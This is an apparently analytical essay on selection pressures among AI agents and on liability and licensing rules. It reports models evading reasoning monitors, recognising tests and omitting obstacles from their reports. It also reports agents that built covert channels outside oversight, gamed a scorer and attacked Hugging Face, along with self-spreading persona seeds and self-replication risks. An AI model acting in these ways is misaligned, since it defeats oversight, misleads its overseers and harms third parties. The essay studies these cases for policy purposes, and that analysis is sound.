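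OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly solve these problems. Its safety document, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It may still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, since the document compares it with GPT-6 Astra instead.

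Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that companies are racing towards better alignment, because models score better on alignment tests and the pressure to release them gives developers a reason to build better alignment tools. Better scores are less reassuring if models learn to recognise the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Selection for good test results could favour honest models, but it could also favour models that behave well only when they detect a test, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

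Withholding a model also doesn't necessarily end its lineage, because a developer can train the next model from the same weights. Exame describes an Axios report, sourced to more than two dozen people, that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had discussed keeping some future models inside the companies. If that happened, usefulness to the companies' own researchers would decide which models had successors. Boudry is reassured by customers' preference for docile models, but those customers would have much less influence.

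Safety incidents probably explain the pauses better than competition does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company strengthened its requirements after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that these requirements slow its releases. Anthropic had also reported security incidents, so both leading companies had reason to slow down at about the same time. Neither faced the situation Anthropic had cited when it dropped its pledge, that of having to stop for long while a competitor raced ahead.

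People Matters reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, partly so that developers who put safety first would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI may also have commercial reasons to want rules that bind its rivals. Still, the proposal makes little sense unless the company expects to lose business by being cautious.

### Traits that sell and traits that gain power

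Sycophancy spreads by looking useful, as Hendrycks expects, but it is also an excess of the docility that Boudry expects. Both can therefore cite the GPT-4o update as support, although OpenAI's quick reversal favours Boudry's view that developers will select against harmful traits once they notice them.

The companies' record is too short and too small to show what competition rewards. The public pauses involved two companies over a few months, and no one can observe whether Anthropic would have kept its pledge without competitors. Companies could provide much better evidence about users. They already test new versions of their models on some customers before launch, so they could also measure how honest and how flattering each version is. Results from dozens of launches would show whether users regularly prefer the more flattering version or whether April 2025 was unusual.

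The traits that please users may not be the ones that would give AI systems power. GPT-4o's admirers were attached to it and paid for subscriptions, but the model had no control over OpenAI's computers or the decision to replace it. Access to firms' systems matters more for harmful dominance. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's example of work for GPT-6.1 Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. A firm that uses the model this way has to give it access to its accounts. Firms that want to save time have a reason to choose agents that need fewer approvals and to give them wider permissions. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings and Hugging Face's metadata cannot show which traits persuade firms to do this.

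## Spread observed among deployed agents and prompts

Firms and developers chose most of the AI systems that have spread through the market. In 2025 and 2026, though, instructions and habits also passed between AI systems without any developer deciding that they should. Three cases left enough evidence to ask what the systems or their users copied, whether the copies varied, whether the differences affected further copying, and whether anyone planned the spread. The first three answers show whether a case meets Lewontin's conditions. The fourth matters because a plan could explain the spread without selection.

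### Chatbot personas that users passed on

In April 2025, a wave of ChatGPT users began reporting that their chatbot had "awakened". Each chatbot had settled into a persona, a lasting character that claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals, recursion and enlightenment. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes searching hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand for such cases. Almost none dated from before January 2025, and the vast majority began with GPT-4o.

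Many of these users then helped their persona make more personas, using two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" stores information about a particular persona so that a user can revive it in a new conversation or in another company's model. Users shared guides to making spores, and the chatbot itself often suggested moving to another model.

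Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort, so the seeds could work on a newer model than the one where most cases began. The test is weaker evidence that a persona inherits anything specific from its seed, because Lopez says that anyone who wants such a persona can get one from almost any model fairly easily. The main themes also seem to have arisen independently in most cases, since users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken for their own insights. A seed may just prompt a model to play a character that many models have already learned, in which case two personas could be alike without one descending from the other.

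The seeds varied. Most described the desired persona, often in odd pseudocode, but one user and persona were spreading seeds with explicit instructions for overwriting the reader's view of reality. Some versions probably worked better than others, and Lopez says the makers tested their seeds. But Lopez does not count how often people reposted each version, so there is no evidence about which differences helped a seed spread.

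Lopez's method of finding cases may also overstate how often personas encourage their own spread. Suppose 10,000 people each become attached to a persona, and 100 of those personas encourage their users to post. If half of those 100 users and 1% of the others post, a search of Reddit will find 149 accounts. About a third of them will involve a persona that encouraged posting, although only 1% of all the personas did so.

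Users certainly planned some of the spread, because they wrote the posts and chose where to put them. It is less clear whether the personas planned any of it. Lopez distinguishes "agentic" parasites, which spread on purpose, from "emergent" ones, which spread because their ideas happen to be self-perpetuating, and thinks that most cases are emergent. The word "parasite" refers to harm to the user, mainly the reinforcement of false beliefs. One reader objected that people who think they are helping a conscious being are guilty of misguided altruism at worst, and that no account of the spread can predict much unless it explains why people choose to repost the text. Another replied that the texts that spread best will include claims of consciousness whether or not those claims are true.

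Both readers have a point. A false claim of consciousness could help a seed spread even if the chatbot had no motive. If the claim harmed the people who believed it, it would be a selfish trait. But it works only if people believe it, so its success depends on who reads it. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, observes that talk of parasites had mostly been descriptive and asks what the idea predicts.

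The personas also depended heavily on GPT-4o. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably in August 2025, probably because OpenAI had withdrawn the model. New cases still appeared, and Lopez expects personas to persist on open-weight models.

### Moltbook and the OpenClaw agents

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs continuously on its owner's computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks. On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where such agents post, comment and vote while people can only watch. Within 72 hours the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), the security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

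*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a significant fraction of the accounts were inactive or did not act autonomously. The number of accounts is therefore a very poor measure of how far anything had spread. The paper also finds that activity grew explosively for a few weeks and then began a slow decline.

Moltbook's agents behaved alike largely because they followed the same instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent joins by installing a file with instructions to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow the steps in it. The agent then checks the feed and perhaps writes something. This is closer to a broadcast than to inheritance, because agents got the routine from the server and not from each other. If Moltbook had changed the second file, every active agent would have changed its behaviour within about half an hour.

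The differences between agents came largely from their owners, who can define an agent's character and duties in their own files. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that these files stay on the machine where the agent runs and are not accessible from Moltbook. The shared routine therefore spread unchanged, and the differences in the owners' files did not spread through the site.

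Posts are a better place to look for selection, because one agent can read another's post and act on it. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined 39,026 posts and classed 18.4% as containing instructions that could prompt other agents to act. It scored posts using a list of words and other cues, including links, so a harmless tip could count. Most comments in reply were neutral, but readers can't tell from a reply whether the agent followed the instruction or passed it on. To find out, researchers could post a harmless instruction in several wordings and track which ones turned up later in other agents' notes and posts.

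People planned much of what happened on Moltbook. Schlicht wanted agents to join, their owners let them, and the owners' instructions shaped what the agents wrote. A reader who found an alarming manifesto could not easily tell whether the agent had written it unprompted or at its owner's request.

Another service, EvoMap, may eventually provide better evidence. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes it as letting agents share and inherit strategies through a "Genome Evolution Protocol". If EvoMap records which agents adopt which strategies, researchers could measure whether some strategies are inherited more often than others. But any selection they found would be in a system that people designed to spread strategies.

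### The message board at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant each to work alone, but they improvised a message board inside a shared software service. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed there were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

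Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest account of the agents' communication. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many agents already had the answers to their tasks but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, largely in the hope of finding clues there.

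The agents passed on discoveries, tools and goals. The agent that started the board sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget. The newcomer, which thought of the sender as its predecessor, later directed hundreds of other agents. OpenAI had launched both agents, so the sender did not create the newcomer, though the exchange resembles a parent passing traits to its offspring.

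Agents also copied each other's habits. On 9 July one agent set up a mailbox where others could leave messages, but none did. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of that attempt, came up with the same idea and received some messages. The next day another agent studied such a mailbox and made its own, which eventually had 124 entries. On 13 July some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. A later wave of agents found the board and began signing their messages too.

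Some habits varied, and some spread further than others. But agents adopted the mailbox because they could see it would make messages easier to find, and the mailbox that went unused may have failed only because it came too early. Wijk and colleagues' evidence fits shared learning much better than selection between lineages. No agent is known to have left more successors because it used a mailbox or joined the attack. OpenAI decided how many agents to launch and how long they could run.

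The board grew by recruitment, as a population can in the model by Crawley and Tanaka, but OpenAI supplied the recruits by launching more agents on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The attack had already weakened considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

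The agents' written reasoning is full of planning. An AI model sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. Agents assigned work, set deadlines and vetoed each other's proposals. A few refused on ethical grounds, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated joined it.

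Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so this resembles the generosity between copies that Hendrycks expects. But kin selection is a poor explanation, because helping did not lead OpenAI to run more copies of the helper. Many volunteers also thought their own tasks were already lost, so they had little to give up. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit of improvising other channels began as an extension of that training.

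These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made mistakes and had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigators' remit.

### What OpenAI's training reinforced

The best evidence of selection in the Hugging Face case comes from before the attack. Agents had built an earlier message board during training in May, when one left a note asking for a missing file and others found it. The technical report says that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

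Agents sometimes got higher scores by working around their restrictions, so training reinforced that behaviour even though nobody at OpenAI had decided to encourage it. Training had reinforced flattery in GPT-4o in much the same way.

This selection may also explain why erasing the first board had little effect. OpenAI wiped every message when it rebuilt the software service in early July, and it restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and built a new board. Their model had trained while the first board existed, so its weights could have retained the habit after the messages were gone. OpenAI thinks the training probably made the idea of leaving messages more obvious to the agents. It could test this by giving the same tasks to a version of the model saved before May and counting how often those agents try to contact each other.

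At first, events mostly went against Carlsmith's expectation that people would notice and correct such problems. An OpenAI team saw some of the message board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the alert to agents using the board but advised that the test need not stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled another security incident on 5 July did not understand the board's significance. Once the company understood what had happened, it locked away the research model's weights.

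### Whether any of these populations evolved

None of the three cases has been shown to meet all of Lewontin's conditions outside a laboratory. The mailboxes and signatures might qualify if the conditions are read loosely, since agents copied these habits with variations, but they arose inside a company's test and there are only a handful of examples. The persona seeds are a stronger candidate, because people copied and altered them in public, and some versions probably spread better than others.

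Researchers could test that claim by using dated copies of the seeds to trace which version came from which, and counting how often each was reposted. They could also run each seed several times on the same model and ask judges to match the resulting personas to the original ones. If the judges did no better than chance, the personas would not be inheriting their particular traits. The seeds could still be evolving as text, as chain letters do, with people more likely to pass on each new version.

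## Liability, licensing and limits on copying

People can change which AI agents spread by changing the rules for those who build and run them. Making a company pay for the harm its agents do makes harmful agents less profitable, which gives the company a reason to run fewer of them. A licensing rule can make it illegal to release or run an agent until a regulator approves it. Limits on copying matter most for agents that could multiply without a company deciding to copy them. All these rules affect how readily an agent spreads, so they can work whether or not the agent plans anything.

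### A careful agent and a careless one

Suppose a careful agent earns its owner 100 a month. A careless one earns 120, but each month it has a 2% chance of causing 2,000 of harm to other people. That harm averages 40 a month, so society does better with the careful agent. The table shows what each agent earns its owner on average under different rules.

| Rule | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
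| No liability | 100 | 120 |
| Owner pays for all harm | 100 | 80 |
| Victims can trace only 40% of harms to the owner | 100 | 104 |
| Owner can pay no more than 500 | 100 | 110 |

If owners copy agents in proportion to these earnings, careless agents grow from 1% of the population to half in about 25 months without liability. With full liability, they fall from half to 1% in about 21 months. Liability stops favouring the careful agent if victims can trace fewer than half of harms, or if the owner cannot pay at least 1,000. Smaller shortfalls can have the same effect in combination. If victims trace 60% of harms and the owner can pay at most 1,500, the careless agent earns 102 and comes out ahead, which neither shortfall would cause alone.

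These averages don't show when accidents happen. An owner with one careless agent has about an even chance of going 34 months without an accident. Someone who copies whichever agent earned more last month will therefore nearly always choose the careless one, even under full liability. Insurance can help because it turns a rare, large loss into a regular cost. An insurer that recognised the careless agent would charge about 40 a month to cover it. But if half of all agents were careless and the insurer couldn't tell which, it would charge about 20 for every agent, and careless agents would still earn 20 more than careful ones.

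### Weil's proposal for tort law

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to rely heavily on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Under American negligence law, victims usually have to prove that a developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably not have to pay if a criminal used its model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

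Weil would apply strict liability, under which people who do something abnormally dangerous must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. Courts already apply it to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. In the worked example, it would increase the share of harms that the owner pays for, because victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, though they would still have to show which agent caused the harm.

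Ordinary liability would not help with disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. To address those, Weil proposes punitive damages in cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and also for the risk it took that a similar system might do something catastrophic.

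Suppose the careless agent belongs to the owner who can pay only 500, and has ten near misses for every disaster, so the chance of a near miss is 20% each month. If courts charged the owner an extra 200 for each near miss, these charges would average 40 a month. This is the same average cost as full liability for the disasters, but the owner could afford each charge.

The method depends on near misses being common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only ten, the damages would probably not make developers do enough about the worst risks. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he grants that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophes. He therefore wants courts to look closely at whether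 preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Preventing only the near misses is a serious problem if selection is at work, because a company that retires each agent that causes a visible accident may be left with agents whose faults are rarer or harder to see.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses requiring anyone who trains or deploys advanced AI to carry insurance. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for one of his talks describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that never has to pay for harm has little to insure against, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that insurance probably won't work without liability.

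Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments pass proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees. His case is stronger for agents run by a solvent company, because victims can find the company, and developers know more about their systems than regulators do. It is weaker for agents that copy themselves, because the harm could keep growing long after a court had taken everything the company owned.

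### What European law covers

The European Union's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) extends strict liability to software. It counts software as a product whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and it treats AI developers as manufacturers. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Victims have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless.

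Some of its provisions suit agents that change after release. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether the product is defective (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it back on the market legally becomes its manufacturer, so responsibility can pass from one company to the next as a lineage of agents is modified. A developer that can still update its software can't avoid liability by saying that a fault in an update arose after the original sale.

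But the directive compensates people only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and some losses of property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so if the cancellation agent kept a customer paying for television they didn't want, the customer could not claim the money back under this law. The directive would cover harm from a chatbot's flattery only if the chatbot was defective and the harm was of a kind the directive recognises. Many traits that competition might favour would therefore remain just as profitable.

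Companies can't claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, even if the directive had already applied. The directive also covers products on the market or in service, whereas the agents were still taking a test, mostly on an internal research model. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents had intensified the argument over who should pay for harm during testing.

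The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with other claims for damages. In certain cases, courts would have presumed that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise. They could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that its internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission had already announced it would abandon the proposal, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice followed on 6 October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided a year later over whether to bring it back.

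Rules on evidence can decide which agent an owner prefers. In the worked example, if these rules raised the share of harms that victims could trace from 40% to 60%, the careless agent would earn 96 instead of 104 and lose its advantage. The revised Product Liability Directive contains rules of this kind for the claims it covers. Germany's new law goes further and lets courts order suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence even when nobody is suing them, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This could help victims trace a harm from one company's agent to the model it runs on. Italy introduced its own presumption of causation in September 2026 and let victims sue liability insurers directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

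### Agents with no owner

An agent that runs on stolen computers has no operator to sue and no profits to lose, so even a large court judgment would not change its reproduction number. Liability can still discourage people from releasing such an agent, but only if they have something to lose and expect investigators to identify them. A criminal who releases one anonymously may meet neither condition.

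Developers are easier to find, and Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the developer of an open-weight model liable for harm the model does after someone else has modified it. That would give companies a reason to test, before they publish a model's weights, whether it can copy itself, but it would do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

Liability could also leave an ownerless agent with fewer places to run. Under the European directive, a manufacturer can be liable when a missing security update makes its product unsafe, and it owes no less if a hacker contributed to the damage, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Makers of cheap television boxes would have a financial reason to fix the weaknesses that a self-copying agent needs. The effect would be slow, because the new rules don't apply to millions of boxes people have already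 bought.

Harm that no single agent causes is even harder to address through liability law. Weil concedes that lawsuits deal badly with long chains of causation, and gives election interference as an example. If people gradually lost control because thousands of firms had each handed a few decisions to AI agents, no victim could identify one firm as the cause.

### Permission, registration, audit and disclosure

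Governments can also act before any harm occurs. People sometimes use "licensing" for several quite different rules:

- Licensing in the strict sense forbids a developer to deploy a system until a regulator has approved it.
- Registration requires the developer to tell the government that the system exists.
- An audit has someone outside the company check what it does.
- Disclosure requires the company to publish its safety plans or report accidents.

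Among licensing, registration, disclosure and audits, only licensing directly stops an agent from spreading. Registration can make liability more effective by making the owner easier to find later. Disclosure changes an agent's fitness only if customers, investors or officials act on what they learn. An audit may change nothing if the auditor can't stop a release.

Hendrycks recommends something like aviation regulation, in which an American agency approves each new aircraft design and later changes to it. He notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. Regulation may not be the only cause, because airlines also had commercial reasons to become safer. A bigger problem with the comparison is that AI agents change more often than aircraft designs. The company with the cancellation agent replaces some of its variants every week. If every change needed a licence, the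 company could hardly improve the agent, but if no change needed one, an approved agent could acquire a harmful trait the following week.

Weil doubts that regulators could write adequate rules for the most advanced systems, because nobody yet knows how to make them safe. He would still consider requiring prior approval, as for new medicines, if near misses turned out to be rare.

The EU AI Act mostly does not require licences. According to Mondaq, it bans a few practices, including manipulative or deceptive AI, and requires an assessment of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Developers of many of these systems carry out the assessment themselves. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful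 general-purpose models to assess and reduce wide-scale risks. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves as one such risk, but the Act does not ban them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of the largest models will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they won't need the state's permission to release a model.

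Both kinds of law can put careful companies at a disadvantage if enforcement is weak. Suppose compliance costs 10 a month, and each month regulators catch one in 20 of the companies that ignore the rules and fine them 100. Ignoring the rules then costs only 5 a month on average, and the fine would have to exceed 200 to make compliance cheaper. Hendrycks expects agents with weak constraints to make this calculation.

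### The red line on copying

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed limits that no AI system should cross. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater capability. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers and calls for governments to register large models and training runs.

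Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but it is not binding. It is also very broad, because it forbids systems from being able to copy themselves, even if they never do. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test, probably violates it already, and anyone can download the model. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes a narrower limit on acts of "unauthorized self-replication".

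The broad version would also restrict some useful agents, such as one that starts two more copies of an online service when demand rises at three in the morning. The ban on self-improvement might apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, since people set its tests but didn't approve each new version. A workable rule could let a person approve copies in advance, for example up to five on named computers for one day. The agent could then respond quickly without its copies continuing to multiply.

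Müller and colleagues believe AI reproduction must remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. *Robot Evolution* had earlier proposed similar control over robots that evolve. A central facility would build all their offspring, limit how many it made each day and test them before release. Its operators could stop evolution by shutting the facility down.

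Central control makes sense for robots because they need factories, but software needs only a computer with enough memory, and there are far too many of those to put under one authority. The largest models need data centres full of specialised chips, which are the closest equivalent to a robot factory, so central control is more realistic for them than for models that run on a laptop.

AI companies' own rules have been less strict than either proposal. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included a danger threshold for self-replication, but in October 2024 the company replaced that threshold with a broader checkpoint for autonomous work, which led to more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed self-replication as a subject for research but set no level of ability at which safeguards would become compulsory. It did set such levels for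 hacking, which many self-copying agents would need.

Rules can also increase an agent's fitness. Hendrycks opposes giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems survive. If an agent had a legal right not to be deleted, its owner would find it much harder to remove a harmful lineage.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Regulators would need some way to tell which systems call for these controls. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks at the whole agent, including its software and surroundings. It would check for five properties:

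- The agent can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its instructions or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading removal.
- It can act on its environment, for example through a browser or cloud services.

One criticism of existing rules is that they focus on a system's intended use and capabilities, and can miss the point at which it becomes a population of agents that persist, change and compete. An example is Continual Harness, a method by which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. The method can also update the underlying model.

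Rana and Singh would forbid agents to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of ancestry, covering prompts and memory as well as models. These records would be useful for research as well as enforcement, because they would show which traits an agent's successors inherited and whether variants with a particular trait left more successors.

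The proposal is less precise about its thresholds. The cancellation agent has most of the five properties, since its prompts persist and vary, renewals select among them, and the agent acts on customers' accounts, but the company makes all the copies. Regulators would have to decide whether an agent with four of the properties needs a lighter set of rules or none. For agents that copy themselves, the reproduction number is a more natural threshold. A regulator could refuse to approve an agent whose copies averaged more than, say, 0.5 successors in a closed test. Setting the limit below one would allow for the possibility that copying is easier outside the test.

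### Identifiers and checks on computing power

Rana and Singh also want agents to carry revocable signatures. A developer could sign an approved agent with a cryptographic key, and banks or other online services could check the signature before dealing with the agent. If the agent proved harmful, the developer would revoke the signature, and every service that checked signatures would immediately reject all copies of the agent. A copy that rewrote its own signed instructions would also invalidate its signature.

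Identifiers would give approved agents an advantage only where services refused to deal with unsigned ones. An unsigned agent might also pretend to be a person, since many websites are open to anyone with a browser. If developers signed an agent's original instructions but not its notes, harmful habits could spread through the notes while the signature remained valid.

Companies that rent out computing power could check who their customers are and limit how much new ones can use. This would make it harder for an agent to open accounts under false names. It would do less about stolen accounts, because their owners have already passed the checks, although sudden changes in use might still reveal the agent.

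How much cloud companies' checks can limit copying depends on where else agents can run. Suppose each copy sets up an average of 1.5 successors on rented computers and 0.4 on household devices, for a reproduction number of 1.9. Checks that prevent 80% of the copying on rented computers reduce that number to 0.7, and the population dies out. But if each copy set up an average of 1.1 successors on household devices alone, the population would keep growing even if the checks stopped all copying on rented computers.

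### When partial limits favour evasive agents

Müller and colleagues insist on complete control because partial control can select for evasion, as cancer drugs select for resistant cells. They are right about the direction of selection, but an imperfect limit can still work as long as it keeps the reproduction number of every variant below one.

Suppose each agent would leave an average of two successors if there were no rules. A new rule prevents 80% of copying by ordinary agents but only 20% by evasive ones, so the average falls to 0.4 for ordinary agents and 1.6 for evasive ones. If the population starts with 990 ordinary agents and ten evasive ones, after ten generations the ordinary agents have almost certainly disappeared, while the evasive ones number about 1,100. If a second rule works in a different way and halves the evasive agents' copying, their average falls to 0.8 and they die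 out too.

The same leaky rule is enough if agents spread less well to begin with. With a starting reproduction number of 1.2, it reduces the ordinary agents to 0.24 and the evasive ones to 0.96, both below the 1 needed to sustain their numbers. This is a good reason to introduce limits early, while agents still copy themselves badly. There will also be fewer copies then, and so fewer chances for an evasive variant to arise. Müller and colleagues' call for early regulation is therefore better supported than their demand for absolute control.

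### Borders and published weights

A country's rules can influence foreign companies that want to sell there. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the revised directive lets victims sue an importer or authorised representative inside it, and sometimes a company that stores and ships the product. Weil warns that strict laws could lead developers to move abroad, and that victims would struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with no assets in the victims' country. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Governments are usually immune from such lawsuits, so liability would do little about a military agent.

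The Beijing statement relies on trade instead. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. A later statement from the same dialogues, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines. Hendrycks points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rival countries can agree on limits. Those treaties have helped, but a small model does not need the kinds of materials and facilities that inspectors can look for in a weapons programme.

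Governments cannot use market access as leverage over an agent that sells nothing. If 90% of the world's suitable computers were in countries with effective limits, an agent could still multiply on the other 10%, where its reproduction number would be as high as before. It could keep sending copies across the border. The strict countries would be safer than without limits, but would have to keep removing new copies for as long as the population abroad survived.

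Publishing a model's weights makes all these rules harder to enforce, because nobody can recall the weights. A licence can prevent publication, but once the weights are public, a regulator can only pursue the people who use the model. The European directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, so the law may still influence which free models companies choose, though it has less influence over hobbyists and almost none over criminals.

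Restricting publication would hurt researchers, who use open weights to study how models behave, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a few large suppliers. That harm is easier to justify for a model that can break into computers and copy itself than for one that can only summarise documents. But small models keep improving, so governments would often have to reconsider which models to restrict.

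### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

Courts and regulators may be too slow to deal with agents that copy themselves in minutes. Hendrycks suggests that many AI systems with different goals could cooperate, with human assistance, to stop any one of them from gaining too much power. He calls this alliance an AI Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up some of their power in return for protection. He also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that groups of early humans united against would-be tyrants.

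If members of the alliance refused to trade with a selfish agent and helped people remove its copies, selfishness would no longer increase an agent's fitness. Hendrycks thinks people should build the technical means for such cooperation early, because it is hard to add security to a system afterwards. He gives the example of the internet, which began as an academic tool.

Hendrycks accepts that an alliance strong enough to control every other AI system might also be strong enough to control people. He says collusion among its members against humans would be catastrophic, and that the alliance would be useless if one member were stronger than all the others combined. He still thinks it plausible that a group with differing goals would be less risky than a single powerful AI.

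It may be hard to guarantee that agents have different goals. Nearly all the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same model, and few refused to take part. An alliance of agents meant to stop a dangerous one could fail all at once if its members were copies of two or three models. They would have to come from different developers and be trained in different ways. But they would also have to cooperate well enough to stop the dangerous agent, and agents that cooperate well are more likely to collude.

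As a safeguard, Hendrycks proposes making the members of an AI alliance depend on people, for example by designing them to work properly only while people are doing well. He doubts that this would last, because systems that escaped the dependence could work more efficiently and spread faster. An alliance that can't approve its own successors or obtain its own computers would be safer, since people could still replace it. But people would then have to keep control of copying and computing power, and the alliance was supposed to help them do that.
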